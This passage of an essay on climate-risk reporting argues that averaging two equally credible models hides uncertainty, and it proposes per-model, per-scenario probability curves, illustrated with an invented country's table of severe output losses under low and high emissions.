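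The 50% is better arithmetic, but it is not a measured risk, because it comes almost entirely from treating "equally credible" as a probability of one half for each model. That step has no basis if the phrase only means that nobody can say which model is better. An analyst who gave the 20% model a weight of 25% would get a 30-year chance of about 25%, and one who gave it 75% would get about 75%. Without weights, the two models support only a range from 0% to almost 100%.

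The average damage curve hides the same unsupported weights and shows even less of the disagreement between models, so Knight's objection is not a reason for governments to return to it. The objection counts against presenting one combined probability as if it were measured, whether as a percentage or inside an expected loss. It has less force against a conditional statement such as "if this model is right, the chance is 20% a year". Within a well-tested weather or storm model, that figure can be close to what Knight meant by risk. The disagreement between models is uncertainty, and a range can show it without giving each model a probability.

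### What an honest report would show

A report should therefore give a separate curve for each combination of model and emissions scenario. The scenarios depend on what governments decide, and averaging over them would hide the effect of those decisions. Somaiya and Holden divide climate uncertainty into scenarios, models and randomness, which suggests the same layout. Each curve would show the randomness within one model and scenario, and comparing the curves would show how much the models and scenarios differ.

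The table shows what this might look like for an invented country. The annual chances change evenly over 25 years, and years are independent within each model.

| Model and emissions | Chance of losing over 15% of output in year 1 | In year 25 | At least once in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, low emissions | 1% | 1% | 22% |
| Model A, high emissions | 1% | 3% | 40% |
| Model B, low emissions | 3% | 5% | 64% |
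| Model B, high emissions | 3% | 11% | 84% |
| Harvests failing on several continents at once | Possible | More likely with high emissions | No number justified |

Cutting emissions lowers the 25-year chance by 18 percentage points in Model A and by 20 in Model B. The models give widely different estimates of future danger but similar estimates of how much the policy reduces it. A minister could not learn this from a single average. A government can apply its own weights to the rows or use one of the decision rules for sets of models. An economist who also knows the size of the losses can calculate the average loss for each row.

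The range for a long period has to be calculated from each model's probability for the whole period, as in the last column. Suppose one model gives a 10% annual chance for the first 15 years and zero for the next 15, while another gives the reverse. Both give a 30-year chance of 79%. A graph of the annual range would show 0% to 10% in every year, and compounding those limits would give a 30-year range of 0% to 96%, even though the two models have the same 30-year result.

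The actual outcome could fall outside the range across models. The range in the table covers two models, and both could be wrong in the same direction. Their curves might also contain guesses, such as the bell curve for Belém, so each curve should come with a note on where its probabilities came from and which ones are based on past events.

The row without numbers describes the risk in words because a blank row would suggest that the risk is zero. Britain's official risk assessment already does something similar. UK Climate Risk's *Chapter 7*, on the economy, explains that reliable British figures are limited or absent for many risks, including those to public finances, and that in these cases its scores reflect how plausible a risk is and how much it could affect. The choice of words also needs to be explained, because "possible" could mean that a physical model has produced the event or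 only that nobody has ruled it out.

This is harder to use than a single line rising towards 100%, and much of the appeal of the boiling frog example is its simple answer. A minister who can use only one result could choose the range for high emissions, a 40% to 84% chance of at least one severe loss in 25 years, with a warning that it leaves out simultaneous harvest failures.
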